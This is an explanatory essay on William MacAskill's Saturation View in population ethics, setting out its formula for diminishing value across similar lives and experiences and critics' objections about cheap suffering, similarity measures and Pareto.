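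MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite. Under Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if it is better for some of them and worse for none. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare.

Suppose Variety contains three people with welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. Raising the other two to 10, while keeping all three lives different, is an improvement by Pareto. By Anonymity, the resulting world is exactly as good as one with three copies of a single life at 10. The world with three copies is therefore better than Variety.

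MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. It could become a practical problem if digital minds are possible, because a civilisation could find the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and make as many copies as its resources allow. Under most existing theories of population ethics, the result would be close to the best possible future.

One of his arguments against this future is that a civilisation that maximised welfare would never create a wonderful experience if another were very slightly better. It would repeat the better one endlessly instead. He also compares lives to achievements and works of art. Reaching the South Pole for the thousandth time seems less valuable than reaching it for the first time, and replicas of Michelangelo's *David* seem less valuable than the original.

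MacAskill expects that most people would rather have a wide range of wonderful experiences than relive their single best moment forever, even if they never got bored. Utilitarians often hold that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, so he argues that variety should matter across lives as well as within one.

Critics question both steps. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), doubts that people can really imagine an experience that never becomes boring, so they may be rejecting the boredom they were told to ignore. A commenter on *The saturation view some responses* says they would enjoy a film as much the twentieth time as the first if they had forgotten it, and would choose the better experience again. Another commenter there accepts that variety matters within a life but thinks people judge their own lives as wholes far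 more than they judge worlds that way.

### How value saturates

On the Saturation View, every life or experience has a type, which describes what it is like apart from how good it is. Its welfare counts towards that type and, to a lesser extent, towards similar types. As welfare of one type accumulates, each further unit adds less value. With a finite number of types, the value of a world is

V = sum over types s of C(s) × [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))].

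I⁺(s) is the total positive welfare at or near type s, and I⁻(s) is the total suffering there. C(s) is the most value that type s can contribute. The saturation function φ starts at 0 and rises more and more slowly towards 1. The full theory replaces the sum with an integral so that types can vary continuously.

MacAskill illustrates the idea with φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Suppose there are two types of life with nothing in common, and C is 1 for each. Six lives of the first type, each with a welfare of 1, give a value of 6/7, or about 0.86. Three lives of each type give 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, although total welfare is still 6. If each life of the second type had a welfare of only 0.5, the mixed world would have three-quarters of the uniform world's total welfare but would still be better, with a value of 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35.

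In this example, the first life of a type adds 0.5, the second adds 0.17 and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. MacAskill does not think real lives lose value this quickly. He prefers a function that stays almost straight until the number of similar lives becomes enormous, so a second copy of a blissful life adds nearly as much as the first. One option is

φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k).

With k = 10, this differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 at halfway to the ceiling.

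The ceiling also limits how much value can come from adding more lives. If welfare adds up, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent lives, a result known as the Repugnant Conclusion. The Saturation View avoids this if lives barely worth living can cover only a small part of the range of types.

### Lives, experiences and the order of events

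The theory can count whole lives or single experiences, and the choice determines which kind of variety matters. Suppose two people each live for two days, and each day contains experience X or Y with a welfare of 1. X and Y have nothing in common, and neither do two lives made up of different experiences.

| World | First person | Second person | Value if experiences count | Value if whole lives count |
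|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated experience | X, X | X, X | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One varied life, copied | X, Y | X, Y | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Two different repetitive lives | X, X | Y, Y | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If repetition is judged by experiences, variety within a life matters as much as variety between lives. If it is judged by whole lives, variety within a life adds value only by raising that life's welfare. A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a life rich in friendship, art, scholarship and sport, and asks whether copying it many times would be so bad. If experiences are the units, those copies could already cover much of what is valuable.

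MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. If the theory counted whole lives, it could favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary lives. He also mentions a two-stage version that would combine experiences into lives and then lives into a world.

None of these values depends on when an experience happens. If experiences count, "X, X, Y, Y" is worth the same as "X, Y, X, Y", even though all the X comes first. Yudkowsky's steady supply of novelty would need a further rule about time.

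The formula would also lead to odd behaviour in the three-room world. Suppose each room is a separate type with the same ceiling, and the agent can move freely for 1,000 steps without discounting. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), it does best to spend about 494 steps in A, 285 in B and 221 in C. The agent spends the most time in A, the worst room, because C approaches its ceiling fastest. Making each ceiling proportional to the room's reward would even out the visits, but the designer would need a reason for choosing those ceilings.

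### When similar lives already exist

Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's forum post, objects that on this view a deep, meaningful and happy life could add almost no value because enough similar people live elsewhere. Its value might even depend on distant aliens nobody can observe. Most people would expect the value of creating a happy person not to depend on strangers the choice doesn't affect.

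MacAskill accepts this consequence but argues that it rarely matters. Each life affects only a tiny part of the range of types, so aliens or ancient Egyptians affect the value of adding a new person only if their experiences resemble that person's. When two populations have no overlap, their values add up. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

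Häberli replies that MacAskill's own case against adding up welfare relies on enormous, unusual populations, so critics can use such populations too. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), going from one million blissful lives to two million of the same type adds about 0.0000005, while a completely new pleasure with a millionth of the welfare of one such life adds about twice as much. A reader of Forethought's newsletter makes a similar point about eating the world's first M&M. A straighter saturation function would require far larger populations to produce this result, but would not rule it out.

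In an infinite universe, every type might already be full, in which case no good action would add anything. MacAskill considers two responses. One accepts that a full world can't improve. The other uses an extended number system with infinitely small quantities, so that another happy life still makes a tiny difference and breaks ties between otherwise equal worlds.

### When more suffering hardly counts

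If suffering saturates too, the same arithmetic is harder to accept. Suppose a world already contains 99 units of one kind of suffering. Another life of that kind, with a welfare of −1, lowers the world's value by only about 0.0001. A life of a new kind with a welfare of 0.001 raises it by about 0.001, so adding both lives makes the world better.

MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. As Häberli says, torture is no less bad from the victim's point of view because other people have already suffered it.

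Counting all suffering in full would avoid the problem but bring back extreme gambles. A certainty of enormous suffering could then be better than an almost certain utopia with a tiny risk of even greater suffering. MacAskill adds that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem when combined with expected value. Suppose someone doesn't know whether the universe is empty or already full of suffering. One option would add a barely good life if the universe is empty, but a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the full universe is close enough to the limit, such a theory recommends this option over doing nothing.

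He would set the limit so low that only astronomical amounts of suffering came near it. This makes the problem rarer without removing it.

Some readers also reject the idea that varied tortures are worse than one torture repeated. MacAskill has mixed feelings about this in his follow-up to *The Saturation View* and suggests that all suffering could count as a single type. Variety would then not make suffering worse. But all suffering would approach the same limit, so even a new form of torture would count for little in a world with enough suffering of other kinds.

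### What counts as similar

Whether a varied world is better can depend entirely on how similarity is measured. The earlier choice was between a world with six lives of the first type, each at welfare 1, and a world with three such lives plus three lives of the second type, each at welfare 0.5. "Overlap" is the fraction of a life's welfare that also counts towards the other type.

| Overlap | Uniform world | Mixed world |
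|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Half | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Complete | 1.71 | 1.64 |

Overlap raises the totals because each life then counts towards both types, so only figures in the same row can be compared. The uniform world becomes better once the overlap exceeds about 26 per cent, even though nobody's life has changed.

Discounting only exact copies would avoid having to choose how similar two things must be to count as repetition, but it would reward trivial changes, as it did with machine states in "Paying less for each repeated state". For this reason, MacAskill rejects a theory that counts identical experiences as one. The best future under that theory might contain a vast number of nearly identical lives, each with a background object in a different shade. On the Saturation View, such lives are discounted almost as much as exact copies would be.

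MacAskill lets theorists choose the types and the distances between them to fit their considered judgements about value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theory built this way will give the results its author wants. Lammens makes a similar complaint about the assumption that barely good lives cover only a small part of the range. Barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones, and then the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

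MacAskill offers some independent support for the assumption. Creative insight and a sense of the sublime don't seem to come in barely pleasant forms, and he sees no reason why many kinds of experience would exist only at that level. This is more convincing for single experiences than for whole lives. A commenter on *The Saturation View* describes endlessly varied lives whose great joys and pains almost cancel out. If experiences count, MacAskill's theory can rank enough of these lives above a smaller number of excellent ones. He accepts that result and does not find it repugnant.

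### Whether anyone benefits from variety

Some people think Homogeneity is the better world. Elliott Thornley points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that what matters is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

Another critic imagines two people in sealed rooms who will never hear of each other. In one world, the first person gets a foot massage and the second gets a wonderful meal. In the other world, both get the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world, yet the first world is better on the Saturation View.

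MacAskill replies that the claim that variety matters is about the pattern of value in the world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that the same objection could be made within a single life, on behalf of the moments that fall short of the best, but a varied life may still be better as a whole.

The critic admits that other moral views also rely on patterns nobody feels. If the two people in sealed rooms have welfare levels of 2 and 10, many would prefer both to have 6, although neither person feels the inequality, and no one feels the total either. The critic replies that adding up welfare only combines things people experience, while a discount for similarity depends on a relation between lives that may affect no one. This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because a preference for equality also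 depends on such a relation.

Lammens explains the appeal of Variety as double counting. People imagine they would be bored in a uniform world, but the stated welfare levels already include any boredom. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that relationships with different people may be part of living well, so a world of copies might never reach the welfare that the thought experiment assumes. On both accounts, variety is good because it makes individual lives better. MacAskill agrees that variety often does this and is a sensible hedge when people are unsure what is valuable. Even allowing for this, he finds Homogeneity worse.

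Cosmos Institute treats variety as a condition for discovering what is valuable. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought people develop through varied situations, and on John Stuart Mill, who argued that societies learn which lives are good by letting people try them. If someone could identify the best life with certainty, discovery would be no reason to keep any other, just as the agent choosing among methods eventually stops trying new ones. Cosmos Institute denies that a theorist could do this, because future people will discover and come to value things nobody can yet predict.
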